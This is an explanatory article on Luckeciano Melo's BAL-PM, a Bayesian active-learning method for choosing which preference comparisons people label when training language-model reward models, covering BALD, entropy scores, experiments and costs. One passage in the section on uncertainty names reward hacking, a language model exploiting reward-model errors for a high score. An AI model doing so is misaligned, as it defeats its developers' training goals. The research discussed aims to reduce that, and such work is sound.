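# Luckeciano C. Melo's work on uncertainty in reward models for language models

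## Why it matters what a reward model does not know

Luckeciano C. Melo is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Oxford. Part of his research is on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and how to tell when those scores are unreliable. He began his doctorate in 2023 in OATML, the machine-learning group of Yarin Gal, who supervises him with Alessandro Abate. According to his OATML page, he wants to design agents that learn efficiently and safely from interaction and adapt to new situations. Before Oxford, he was an applied scientist at Microsoft, where he worked partly on language models that interpret web pages.

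### From preferences to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A language model already trained on a large body of text produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one, which creates a preference label. Developers then copy the language model, replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on thousands of these labels. The trained copy, called the reward model, then scores new answers from the original language model, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

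Labels are verdicts on pairs, while the reward model scores one answer at a time. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt x and answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives A a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under this formula.

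The formula has no term for how much evidence supports a reward. A prediction of 0.5 can come from a hundred people who split evenly over similar pairs, or from a pair so unlike the training data that the network's output is little better than a guess. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that many parameter settings fit the same finite set of labels about equally well but may disagree on new answers. Ordinary training keeps one of these settings and ignores the others. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, found such disagreement in practice when they compared reward models on many open datasets, and they attribute it to small datasets and the randomness of the training procedure.

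An estimate of this hidden uncertainty could help developers choose which comparisons to have people label. Because labels are expensive, they could prioritize the comparisons that would improve the reward model most, a practice called active learning. When using the reward model, they could also discount rewards that rest on little evidence. The language model would then gain less from reward hacking, or exploiting the reward model's errors for a high score. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, mentions both uses and adds that researchers had adopted uncertainty-aware reward models without comparing them thoroughly.

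A deployed system can also decline to answer when the reward model's score is doubtful. Geoffrey Irving, then at DeepMind, gave an example in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022). DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs its answers with quotations, scored 67% on a set of everyday questions when it answered all of them. When it used its reward model to skip about a third, it scored 80% on the rest. That reward model had no special measure of uncertainty, and Irving expected a better measure to improve the mechanism.

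### Noise and ignorance

Irving used a coin to explain to Filan why one number for uncertainty is not enough. Before a fair coin is tossed, the chance of heads is 50%, and no practical amount of study will improve that estimate. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the chance is still 50% for an onlooker, but lifting the hand settles it. Aleatoric uncertainty, like that before the toss, comes from noise in the labels and does not shrink with more data. Epistemic uncertainty, like that about the covered coin, comes from a lack of knowledge and does shrink with more data. Predictive uncertainty is the total of the two.

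Preference labels are very noisy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) cites four earlier studies for typical agreement among labellers of 60% to 75%. Two people who answered at random would agree half the time. If we assume for simplicity that all comparisons are equally hard and people judge independently, 60% agreement means that each person picks the more popular answer only about 72% of the time, and 75% agreement means about 85%.

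Some comparisons include one plainly bad answer, while others come down to taste or mood. An active learner that requests labels wherever its total uncertainty is highest will therefore tend to collect matters of taste, and those labels will teach it little. It needs only the epistemic part of its uncertainty to choose labels. Irving told Filan that separating out this part matters less for declining to answer if the system must decide on the spot. It matters again if the system can gather more information first.

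### BALD

A widely used way to isolate the epistemic part is Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It requires several plausible versions of the model in place of one. In Bayesian terms these are draws from a probability distribution over the parameters θ, given the data so far. In practice they are often an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately. For a candidate comparison x with unknown label y, the score is

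BALD(x) = H[average over θ of p(y | x, θ)] − average over θ of H[p(y | x, θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), in units called nats. It peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The first term of the score is the predictive uncertainty of the whole ensemble. The second is the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, which estimates the noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty due to disagreement among the members.

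With an ensemble of two, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top three rows have the same average, so a rule that uses only the average treats them the same. When both members give 0.5, both rate the two responses as equally likely to be preferred, and BALD assigns no value to a label. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, each is confident and at least one is badly wrong. A label will help to show which, so the BALD score is higher, at about 0.37 nats.

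The underlying idea is much older than neural language models. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), used Shannon's information theory to measure how much information an experiment can be expected to provide about an unknown parameter, and applied the measure to the design of experiments. Statisticians still call it Lindley's measure (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, 2010). Computing it directly is awkward because the learner must work out how the distribution over all the parameters would change for every candidate question and every possible answer.

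Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave the method its name, BALD, and its convenient form. The information a label carries about the parameters equals the information the parameters carry about the label, so it can be computed from entropies of the label, which here has only two values. The paper also covered preferences, treating a comparison of two items as a classification problem that depends on the difference between two hidden scores. Bradley-Terry does much the same, with a slightly different curve from difference to probability. Melo and colleagues credit BALD to Lindley, who is the source of the principle but not of the name or the workable formula.

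### The line of work Melo builds on

Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, statistical models that provide a distribution over possible functions. An ordinary neural network has only one setting of its parameters, so it doesn't provide several models whose predictions could disagree. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) offered a substitute that takes little extra compute. They showed that training with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units of the network, amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. If dropout stays on at prediction time and the same input goes through the network several times, each pass acts as a different plausible model, and the spread of the outputs indicates uncertainty.

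Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) combined BALD with dropout in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and let the network choose ten more at a time. With random choices, the network needed 835 chosen images to reduce its error to 5%. With BALD it needed 335, and with the best rule they tried, which picks the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability, it needed 295. With predictive entropy, which does not subtract noise, it needed 355, almost as few as with BALD, presumably because people rarely disagree about which digit they see. Success on such data is weak evidence about preference labels, where the noise is large.

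Taking the ten highest-scoring images at once can select near-copies, and this problem gets worse with larger batches. If the pool contains three near-copies of an informative image, all three score highly and are sent for labelling, although labelling one makes the other two labels nearly useless. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), by then at OATML in Oxford, demonstrated this in *BatchBALD* by adding two slightly noisy copies of every digit to the training set. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random choice. BatchBALD scores the whole batch by how much information its labels together carry about the parameters, so overlapping information counts only once. There are too many possible batches to check them all, so BatchBALD adds one point at a time, which is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. On the ordinary digits, it reached 95% accuracy with a median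 of 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD.

Even with the shortcut, the joint calculation is slow. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues found that it took 566 seconds to pick a batch of ten from a pool of 10,000 images, and more than eight hours to pick 500. Their alternative took 0.2 seconds in both cases. They observed that after the first few labels arrive and the model retrains, the ranking of the remaining points changes, especially among the top scorers. Their method therefore draws points at random, with higher scores making selection more likely. In one version, the probability is proportional to the score raised to a power β. A very large β gives the plain top-scoring batch, and a β of zero gives uniform random choice. The results were competitive with BatchBALD, although the method doesn't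 check whether two chosen points resemble each other.

Speed matters for language models because collecting labels one comparison at a time is unrealistic. According to the slides for Melo, Tigas and colleagues' 2024 conference paper, many people label in parallel, retraining is expensive, and large-scale feedback collection takes months.

### A negative result on language models

Gleave and Irving had already tried active learning on a language reward model, without success. Their training pool held 92,858 human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The reward model had 417 million parameters. To build an ensemble, they made several copies of one pre-trained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each copy in full on its own random half of the chosen data. The learner could reveal 4,096 labels. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and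 kept the one that its selection rule ranked highest.

Over five training runs, none of three rules for choosing comparisons did significantly better than random choice, either on held-out Reddit posts or on news articles, which the model had not seen in training. Uncertainty sampling took the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. Thompson sampling picked an ensemble member at random and chose by that member's highest predicted reward. The variance rule took the comparison on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most.

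Melo and colleagues describe this work as an application of BALD and call its variance rule equivalent, which is a little loose. Variance and BALD are both zero when the ensemble members agree, and both grow as the members diverge, but they can rank comparisons differently. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same variance as predictions of 0.99 and 0.79, but BALD scores the second pair three times as high. Using BALD instead is unlikely to improve the result, since both rules depend on whether the ensemble disagrees on the right comparisons.

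Gleave and Irving tested this in a further experiment. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth, then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities. Because they knew the noise in these labels exactly, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The members did disagree more, but only slightly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence came true about 70% of the time, but the ensemble did not reliably separate noise in the labels from its own ignorance.

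They attribute this to the ensemble's members being too alike. All of them started from the same pre-trained model, and training on a few thousand labels changed them only slightly, so they shared its mistakes. Two ways of saving labels would then conflict: starting from a pre-trained model reduces the number of labels needed, but it also removes the diversity an ensemble needs to estimate uncertainty. They suggested pre-training several language models, or finding methods that work despite the lack of diversity. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later gave their explanation some support, reporting that reward models built on the same pre-training data have limited diversity.

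Gleave and Irving did not train an ensemble from separate pre-trained models, so their experiments do not establish the cause. They also acknowledged that random choice may be hard to beat on summarisation. Irving called the paper "a partial negative result" in his conversation with Filan. He thought the shared starting model was part of the problem but was not confident that it was the whole problem. The cause matters for Melo's method because BAL-PM also draws its ensemble from a single language model.

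## How BAL-PM chooses which comparisons people should label

Melo, Panagiotis Tigas, Alessandro Abate and Yarin Gal developed the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), which fills a large batch with comparisons that are informative and differ from one another. It still measures epistemic uncertainty with BALD, but adds a bonus for prompts unlike those it has already chosen.

### Why BALD alone fills a batch with near-copies

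In their experiments, Melo and colleagues collect labels in batches of 320. An exact selection rule would evaluate all 320 comparisons jointly. Because each label has two possible values, a batch has 2^320 possible outcomes. BatchBALD reduces the computation by adding one comparison at a time, but Melo and colleagues call even greedy methods like this "very expensive and impractical" in their conference slides.

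Plain BALD takes little computation because it scores each comparison separately, then sorts the scores and takes the top 320. But the Reddit data contain several pairs of summaries for the same post. If the ensemble's predictions differ for one pair, they will often differ for the others too, since the pairs share the post and much of the wording. The top 320 can therefore include many similar comparisons.

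Melo and colleagues print extracts from the first batches that each method chose. They report that BALD sometimes picked the same post more than ten times, and one post appears ten times in the printed extract. These repeated labels would still have some value, because the summaries differ from pair to pair. But after two or three of them, a retrained model would probably have ranked the remaining pairs for that post lower. BALD can't make that correction because the model isn't retrained within a batch.

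### The steps of the algorithm

BAL-PM makes part of the correction without waiting for labels. It works as follows:

1. Run a language model over every prompt, and over every prompt together with each of its answers, and store the model's internal features. The language model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters never change.
2. Train the ensemble of adapters on the labels collected so far.
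3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of every unlabelled comparison.
4. Add β times an entropy score for the comparison's prompt.
5. Put the comparison with the highest total into the batch.
6. Raise the neighbour count of every prompt close to the chosen one, which lowers its entropy score, and go back to step 4 until the batch holds 320 comparisons.
7. Collect people's labels for the batch, add them to the training data and go back to step 2.

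The uncertainty scores change only when new labels arrive, so they stay the same while a batch fills up. The neighbour counts make later comparisons on a subject less attractive than the first. BAL-PM therefore accounts for similarity between the prompts of the comparisons it chooses, unlike the random draws of Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues.

### The ensemble of adapters

An adapter here is a small network on top of the frozen language model. It takes the stored features of a prompt and one answer, passes them through layers of 2,048 and 256 units, and outputs a reward. BALD measures the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained adapters.

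The paper gives the layer sizes but not the number of adapters, which makes its uncertainty scores harder to reproduce exactly. *RewardUQ* used 20 small networks in its own version of the design, but Melo and colleagues may have used a different number.

Gleave and Irving thought their ensemble's members were too alike, and BAL-PM's have even more in common because they permanently share the language model's features. But each adapter has several new layers of its own rather than just one, so the adapters can disagree about how to use the features, though not about anything the features leave out. If the language model represents a good and a bad answer in almost the same way, all of the adapters are likely to miss the difference.

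### The selection rule

For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂, BAL-PM picks the comparison with the highest value of

U(x, y₁, y₂) + β e(x), where e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n + 1)/d

U is the BALD score, in nats. The weight β sets how much variety counts against uncertainty, and the paper uses 0.01. D(x) is the distance, in the language model's feature space, from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts in the pool, with k = 13. (Some versions of the formula double this distance, which adds the same constant to every score and changes no ranking.) The count n is the number of prompts within that distance that already have labels or a place in the current batch. The number d stands for the dimension of the feature space, and the paper sets it to 1. Finally, ψ is the digamma function, a close relative of the logarithm. For whole numbers,

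ψ(n + 1) = −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

and ψ(1) is simply −0.577.

The entropy score estimates how thinly the chosen prompts are spread around x. Entropy is the average of minus the log of the density, so a set of prompts has high entropy when few of them sit in crowded regions. A ball around x contains n chosen prompts, and its volume is proportional to D(x) to the power d, so minus the log of the density there is d log D(x) − log n, up to a constant. The score e(x) is this quantity divided by d, with log n replaced by ψ(n + 1), which stays finite when n is zero. A prompt scores high if it lies in a sparse part of the pool or if the learner has chosen few prompts near it.

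The entropy score e(x) does not depend on the answers, so all comparisons on one Reddit post get the same score, and only U ranks them against each other. The score includes only the candidate's own contribution to the entropy and leaves out the small effect that a new prompt has on the density around its neighbours.

### Why distances come from the whole pool

There is an older and more direct way to estimate entropy from distances, the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator. Applied to N chosen prompts, it is

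H ≈ (d/N) Σ log Dᵢ − ψ(k) + constants

where Dᵢ is the distance from prompt i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the chosen prompts. The number of neighbours is fixed at k, so all the information is in the distances.

This works poorly when there are few labels. After one batch of 320, the 13 nearest labelled prompts make up about 4% of the labelled set, and a ball large enough to hold them may cover many unrelated subjects. Suppose one candidate belongs to a tight group of posts about flatmates, two of which already have labels, and another belongs to a group about tax with no labels. The 13th nearest labelled prompt may be about equally far from both, and the estimator would then rate them the same.

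Melo and colleagues instead use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in 2004 to estimate mutual information:

H ≈ (d/N) Σ log Dᵢ − (1/N) Σ ψ(nᵢ + 1) + constants

In its original setting, the estimator finds a distance in the space of two variables, then counts neighbours in the space of one of them. BAL-PM similarly uses the whole pool of prompts to find distances, but counts only the chosen prompts. Because the pool holds tens of thousands of posts, the ball around each prompt is small and fits its immediate surroundings. In the example, the post about flatmates would have a count of two and the post about tax a count of zero, so BAL-PM would prefer the post about tax if all else were equal. Using the unlabelled prompts adds no work, because the learner needs their features anyway.

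### A worked example

With β = 0.01 and d = 1, we can calculate how much uncertainty a prompt needs to make up for having neighbours that were already chosen. The last column assumes that both prompts have the same D(x).

| Chosen neighbours, n | ψ(n + 1) | Extra uncertainty needed to match a prompt with none (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.577 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 1.706 | 0.023 |
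| 12 | 2.526 | 0.031 |

Suppose comparison A has an uncertainty of 0.060 and five chosen neighbours, while comparison B has an uncertainty of 0.040 and none. Suppose also that D(x) is 1 for both, so log D(x) is zero. A's total is 0.060 − 0.01 × 1.706, or about 0.043, and B's is 0.040 + 0.01 × 0.577, or about 0.046. BALD alone would choose A, but BAL-PM chooses B. If A's uncertainty were 0.070, its lead of 0.030 in uncertainty would exceed the 0.023 difference due to neighbours, and BAL-PM would also choose A.

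These amounts are small compared with the largest possible BALD score of 0.693, but large compared with the scores from mild disagreement. Five chosen neighbours more than cancel the 0.020 from predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, but no number of neighbours in the table comes close to offsetting the 0.368 from predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. So the entropy score mostly decides between comparisons of similar uncertainty, and BAL-PM can still choose a comparison with sharp disagreement in a crowded region.

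The penalty, which discourages repetition but never forbids it, also grows more slowly with each neighbour. The first neighbour adds 0.010, the second adds 0.005 and the twelfth adds less than 0.001.

### What makes it cheap

Running the language model takes the most compute in BAL-PM, but because the model is frozen, one pass per prompt and one per answer are enough for the whole project. An ensemble of five fully trained language models would have to score the pool again after every batch. For a pool the size of Gleave and Irving's, with 92,858 comparisons and therefore 185,716 answers, each round of scoring would take about 930,000 passes through a large network. Over 20 batches, or 6,400 labels, that comes to more than 18 million passes, in addition to retraining all five models 20 times.

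After that, the features are a table of numbers. Melo published such a table for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3, *llama370b-features-reddit*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, under the user name luckeciano. The training file is 12.9 gigabytes. The entropy score needs features for the Reddit posts alone, and the same account has a separate 4.87-gigabyte file of these from another model, *mistral8x22b-reddit-post-features*.

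Only the adapters need retraining. Llama 3 70B has features of 8,192 numbers, so an adapter with layers of 2,048 and 256 units has about 17 million parameters, roughly 1/4,000 as many as the language model. The entropy score adds little computation. Because the features never change, a program can compute the distances between prompts once and store them. Filling a batch then only requires increasing some counts and finding the highest total 320 times.

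The later paper *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also keeps a language model frozen and retrains only small reward networks on its features, but it measures uncertainty by the spread of their rewards instead of BALD. The paper leaves open how the size of the language model or of the ensemble affects the quality of the choices.

### Weaknesses of the design

In their slides, Melo and colleagues name one limitation, a "strong reliance on the quality of the LLM feature space". Both parts of the selection rule depend on these features. The adapters evaluate answers using only the stored features, and the entropy score treats two prompts as similar if their features are close, even if people's preferences about them have nothing in common. Collecting more labels cannot improve poor features because the language model is not trained on the labels.

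*RewardUQ* provides evidence that the choice of frozen model matters. It tested ensembles of small networks on frozen models, citing Melo and colleagues among those who use this design, and scored them for accuracy and for how well their confidence matched their correctness. The ensembles did worse than methods that also adjust the language model when they were built on generic Qwen 3 models. They did much better on Skywork models, which are versions of Qwen 3 already tuned for reward modelling.

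That remedy is awkward for active learning, because BAL-PM is meant to need few labels and the Skywork models were trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It could still make sense for a developer who takes features from a public reward model and collects new labels for a specialised subject. *RewardUQ* did not run active learning, so it does not show how much the remedy would improve the choice of comparisons.

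BAL-PM may also have what Melo and colleagues call the "noisy TV" problem. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for novelty may stay in front of a television showing static because every frame is new. Similarly, BAL-PM could keep choosing nonsense prompts. If these prompts are scattered across the feature space, each is far from everything else and has few chosen neighbours, however many nonsense prompts people have already labelled.

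With β = 0.01 the direct effect is modest: a prompt ten times as far from its neighbours as another gains 0.023, as much as it would lose from having five chosen neighbours. But the adapters may also disagree strongly about text unlike anything in their training data, and then both terms would raise the same useless prompt's ranking. Such text is probably rare in a curated dataset, but it would be more common in prompts collected from the public, so a developer would want to filter those first.

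Melo and colleagues also treat d as a setting to tune rather than the true number of features. If d were the true number, 8,192 for Llama 3 70B, five chosen neighbours would lower the total by only about 0.000003, and the counts would have almost no influence. At d = 1 the counts matter, but e(x) no longer estimates the entropy of the actual feature space and works more as a score for variety, controlled by d and β. Researchers can try several settings on an existing dataset because the labels are already there. Someone collecting new labels would have to fix both values in advance or pay for extra labels to find out which settings work.

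## What the BAL-PM experiments show, and how far they reach

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on comparisons that people had already labelled. They hid each label until a selection rule picked its comparison, so they could test many rules without hiring anyone. The pool held 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the same pool on which Gleave and Irving found no benefit from active learning. In each of 75 rounds, the learner picked 320 comparisons and retrained its adapters, for a total of 24,000 labels. The researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds.

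They evaluated the reward model on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The news comparisons were an out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data.

The experiments measured log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label people chose, averaged over the test comparisons. A model that always predicts 50% scores −0.693. Even a perfect model could not score close to zero, because labellers often disagree. With equally hard comparisons, the best possible score would be about −0.59 if two labellers agreed 60% of the time, and about −0.42 if they agreed 75% of the time. The selection rules are therefore compared within a narrow range of scores.

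### How many labels BAL-PM saved

BAL-PM matched random choice with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit test and 68% fewer on the news test. If random choice needed 24,000 labels to reach a given score, BAL-PM would need about 16,000 for Reddit and 7,700 for news. BAL-PM also did better than the weighted random draws of Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues.

Savings in labels can make a small difference in quality look large, because reward models improve slowly once they have many labels. Suppose a model trained on randomly chosen labels scores −0.600 with 8,000 labels and −0.595 with 24,000. A selection rule that reaches −0.595 with 8,000 labels uses two thirds fewer, but its score is only 0.005 better than random choice gives with the same number. This may explain some of the 68% saving on the news test, since a model trained only on Reddit posts can learn only so much about news. The news test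 is also much smaller, so its result is less precise.

A reward model trained on 24,000 labels selected with BAL-PM matched one trained on the whole pool of about 93,000. If BAL-PM's 33% saving over random selection held at that level, random selection would have needed about 36,000 labels to do the same. Random selection alone would therefore have saved about 57,000 of the roughly 69,000 labels, and BAL-PM saved the other 12,000 or so.

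Gleave and Irving's negative result on the same pool does not contradict these findings. They stopped at 4,096 labels, a total BAL-PM passes in its 13th round. They also selected from only 16 candidates at a time and used a much smaller language model. It's hard to say which of these differences mattered.

### Which parts of the method matter

Melo and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of BAL-PM to see what each contributes. The full rule did better than versions missing either the entropy score or the uncertainty score. Removing the entropy score leaves plain BALD, while removing the uncertainty score leaves a rule that only spreads labels over different prompts, regardless of what the reward model has yet to learn.

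Another version that used predictive uncertainty instead of epistemic uncertainty also did worse. This supports subtracting noise from predictive uncertainty, as BALD does. Gal and colleagues could not test this step because their handwritten digits had too little noise.

The choice of entropy estimator also mattered. Measuring distances across the whole pool, as BAL-PM does, required about 20% fewer labels than measuring them only among the chosen prompts, which is a large share of the total saving.

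The saving barely changed with the size of the base model, ranging from 31% to 33% across models of about 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. However, the models differed in training as well as size. The paper describes them as purely pre-trained, but its appendix lists the smallest as OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on instructions and answers, most of them generated by GPT-4. This fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the saving, which was about the same with the larger models, but it could hide an effect of size.

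### From a better reward model to a better language model

Log-likelihood on held-out labels is only indirect evidence of what developers want, a better language model. Melo and colleagues did not train a language model with the reward models from their main experiments. They rely on earlier research and a toy simulation to link log-likelihood to language model quality.

A reward model could do better on the Reddit test and still be just as easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning changes the answers it has to score. The test uses summaries from the same project as the training pool. A language model in training moves away from such summaries towards whatever scores highly, including answers on which the reward model is wrong.

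*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates reward models on more than log-likelihood. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, its reward models picked the best of eight answers from a language model, and two larger public reward models judged the picks. This tests whether a reward model can find good answers among several, but the language model that produced them had not been trained on the reward model's scores. The paper treats the effect of reward-model quality on the final language model as an open question.

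Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, raise a related objection to BAL-PM and similar methods. These methods choose which data to label without taking into account the language model that will be trained on it, and the improvement in the reward model may be lost in a later round of reinforcement learning. To show that the choice of language model matters, they fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-2B, on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference data. One set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. The result suggests that a set of labels chosen once may not suit every model, though few language models will differ as neatly as these two, which the researchers built from separate clusters of data.

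### One task and one set of labels

All the human labels in the BAL-PM experiments, including those for the news test, come from a single summarisation project at OpenAI. The 68% figure therefore shows that the saving carries over to new texts, but gives little evidence about new tasks or other groups of labellers. People judging computer code or medical advice may disagree for different reasons, and a language model's features may represent those subjects less well.

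The Reddit pool also suits BAL-PM because many of its posts have several comparisons, so avoiding repeated prompts can help more than it would in a dataset where each prompt appears once. In such a dataset, BAL-PM could still avoid prompts on similar subjects, but its advantage over plain BALD would probably shrink.

The labels, however, are real, noisy human judgements. Most later experiments on active preference learning use AI labellers, whose labels are usually more consistent.

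### What the saving is worth

In their slides, Melo and colleagues put the price of 100,000 preference labels at "hundreds to millions of dollars". That is a very wide range, from less than a cent per label to $10 or more. They estimate that BAL-PM could save hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of labelling work at the current scale of language models. Whether it does depends mostly on the price:

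| Price per label | A third off 24,000 labels | A third off 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $80 | about $330 |
| $1 | $8,000 | about $33,000 |
| $10 | $80,000 | about $330,000 |

Saving at least $100,000 on a project of 100,000 labels requires a price of about $3 per label. That price is plausible for specialists, and the slides mention medicine and science as especially expensive. But the evidence for the 33% saving comes from labeling summaries of Reddit posts, which takes no specialist knowledge.

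The money saved on labels must also cover the extra computation needed to choose which comparisons to label. To train on 24,000 random comparisons, a developer needs the language model's features for 48,000 answers. BAL-PM needs them for all 185,716 answers in the pool before it can choose. At $10 per label this extra computation hardly matters, but at a cent per label it could cost more than the labels it saves.

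AI labellers bring the price down towards the bottom of the table, and researchers now use them routinely. Lin and colleagues used a public reward model to label new answers because paying people in every round would have cost too much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used several AI judges, including three versions of GPT-5.

Cheap AI labels are not always good substitutes for human ones, though. Oh and colleagues trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. When DeBERTa, a small, weak judge, supplied the labels, it often rated the trained model's answers above the original model's more than 90% of the time, yet accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Stronger judges caused less damage. Human labels are therefore likely to remain valuable where no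 reliable AI judge exists, which is also where reducing the number needed matters most.

### How well small ensembles measure uncertainty

No independent study appears to have run BAL-PM. Lin and colleagues cite it but do not compare their method with it in their main experiments. Later work has tested several of BAL-PM's components, though.

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Two keep the language model frozen and add either an ensemble of small networks, like BAL-PM's, or a single linear layer with a formula for its uncertainty. The other two adjust the language model, one with an ensemble of small trainable additions and the other with dropout. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible rewards. If the ranges for two answers don't overlap, the prediction of which is better counts as confident. The main score rises with confident correct predictions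 and falls with confident wrong ones.

Of the four, the linear layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most.

*RewardUQ* found that larger models helped less and less, which it attributes to overconfidence. With the small-network ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the plausible ranges became much less reliable, possibly because the networks overfitted. BAL-PM used base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, so it might have the same problem, but its steady saving across three sizes suggests that this did little harm to its choices. The two findings are hard to compare directly because *RewardUQ* used much narrower networks and did not run active learning.

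*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active learning with several uncertainty measures. Active choice clearly beat random choice on log-likelihood with an ensemble of networks, but not with dropout. The paper's own method, which needs much less computation than its closest rival, also failed to beat random choice in that comparison. This gives some support to BAL-PM's use of an ensemble and shows that an active learner can fail because of its uncertainty measure even when its selection rule is sound.

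### Choosing by Fisher information

BAL-PM handles repetition by counting neighbouring prompts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use an older idea from the statistics of experimental design. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a linear function of its features and choose a batch with a large Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels would pin down that layer:

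I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the features of the two answers, and p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so the rule gives more weight to pairs where p is near 0.5. The matrix d dᵀ records the direction in which the answers differ.

The rule, called D-optimality, maximises the determinant of I, which grows fastest when the comparisons cover different directions. Suppose I starts as the identity matrix and each comparison adds one unit of information. Two comparisons in the same direction raise the determinant from 1 to 3, while two in perpendicular directions raise it to 4. The rule can therefore distinguish two comparisons on the same prompt if their answers differ in different ways, whereas BAL-PM's entropy score gives them the same value. However, D-optimality uses the predictions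 of only one network, while BALD can use the disagreement among several.

The two approaches are closely related. If the distribution over the last layer's parameters is Gaussian, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance. A version of D-optimality that includes past labels then reduces the same uncertainty that BALD targets.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which comparisons to label, using two Anthropic datasets about helpful and harmless answers and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They checked how well each reward model ranked 500 answers to a test prompt and how good its top choice was. The two versions of D-optimality did best and varied least between runs. BatchBALD did worse, as did a rule that picks the comparisons with predictions closest to 50%. Smaller batches helped D-optimality, and retraining took only minutes. BAL-PM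 might therefore also gain from batches smaller than 320 when labellers can work in smaller batches.

They also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, which made labels more useful for most rules. BAL-PM did not have this option, because each Reddit comparison involves two summaries of one post. But other reward models supplied all the labels in these experiments. A reward model can easily score an answer about cooking against one about tax, while a person may find the comparison strange and judge it less consistently. The gain may therefore be smaller with human labellers.

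### When random choice is hard to beat

Active learning has also worked for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on 256,000 selected examples found errors in reasoning better than one trained on 256,000 random examples. Its training loss was also about 0.05 higher. The paper interprets this as a sign that the selected examples were harder and more informative, though noisier labels could also raise the loss.

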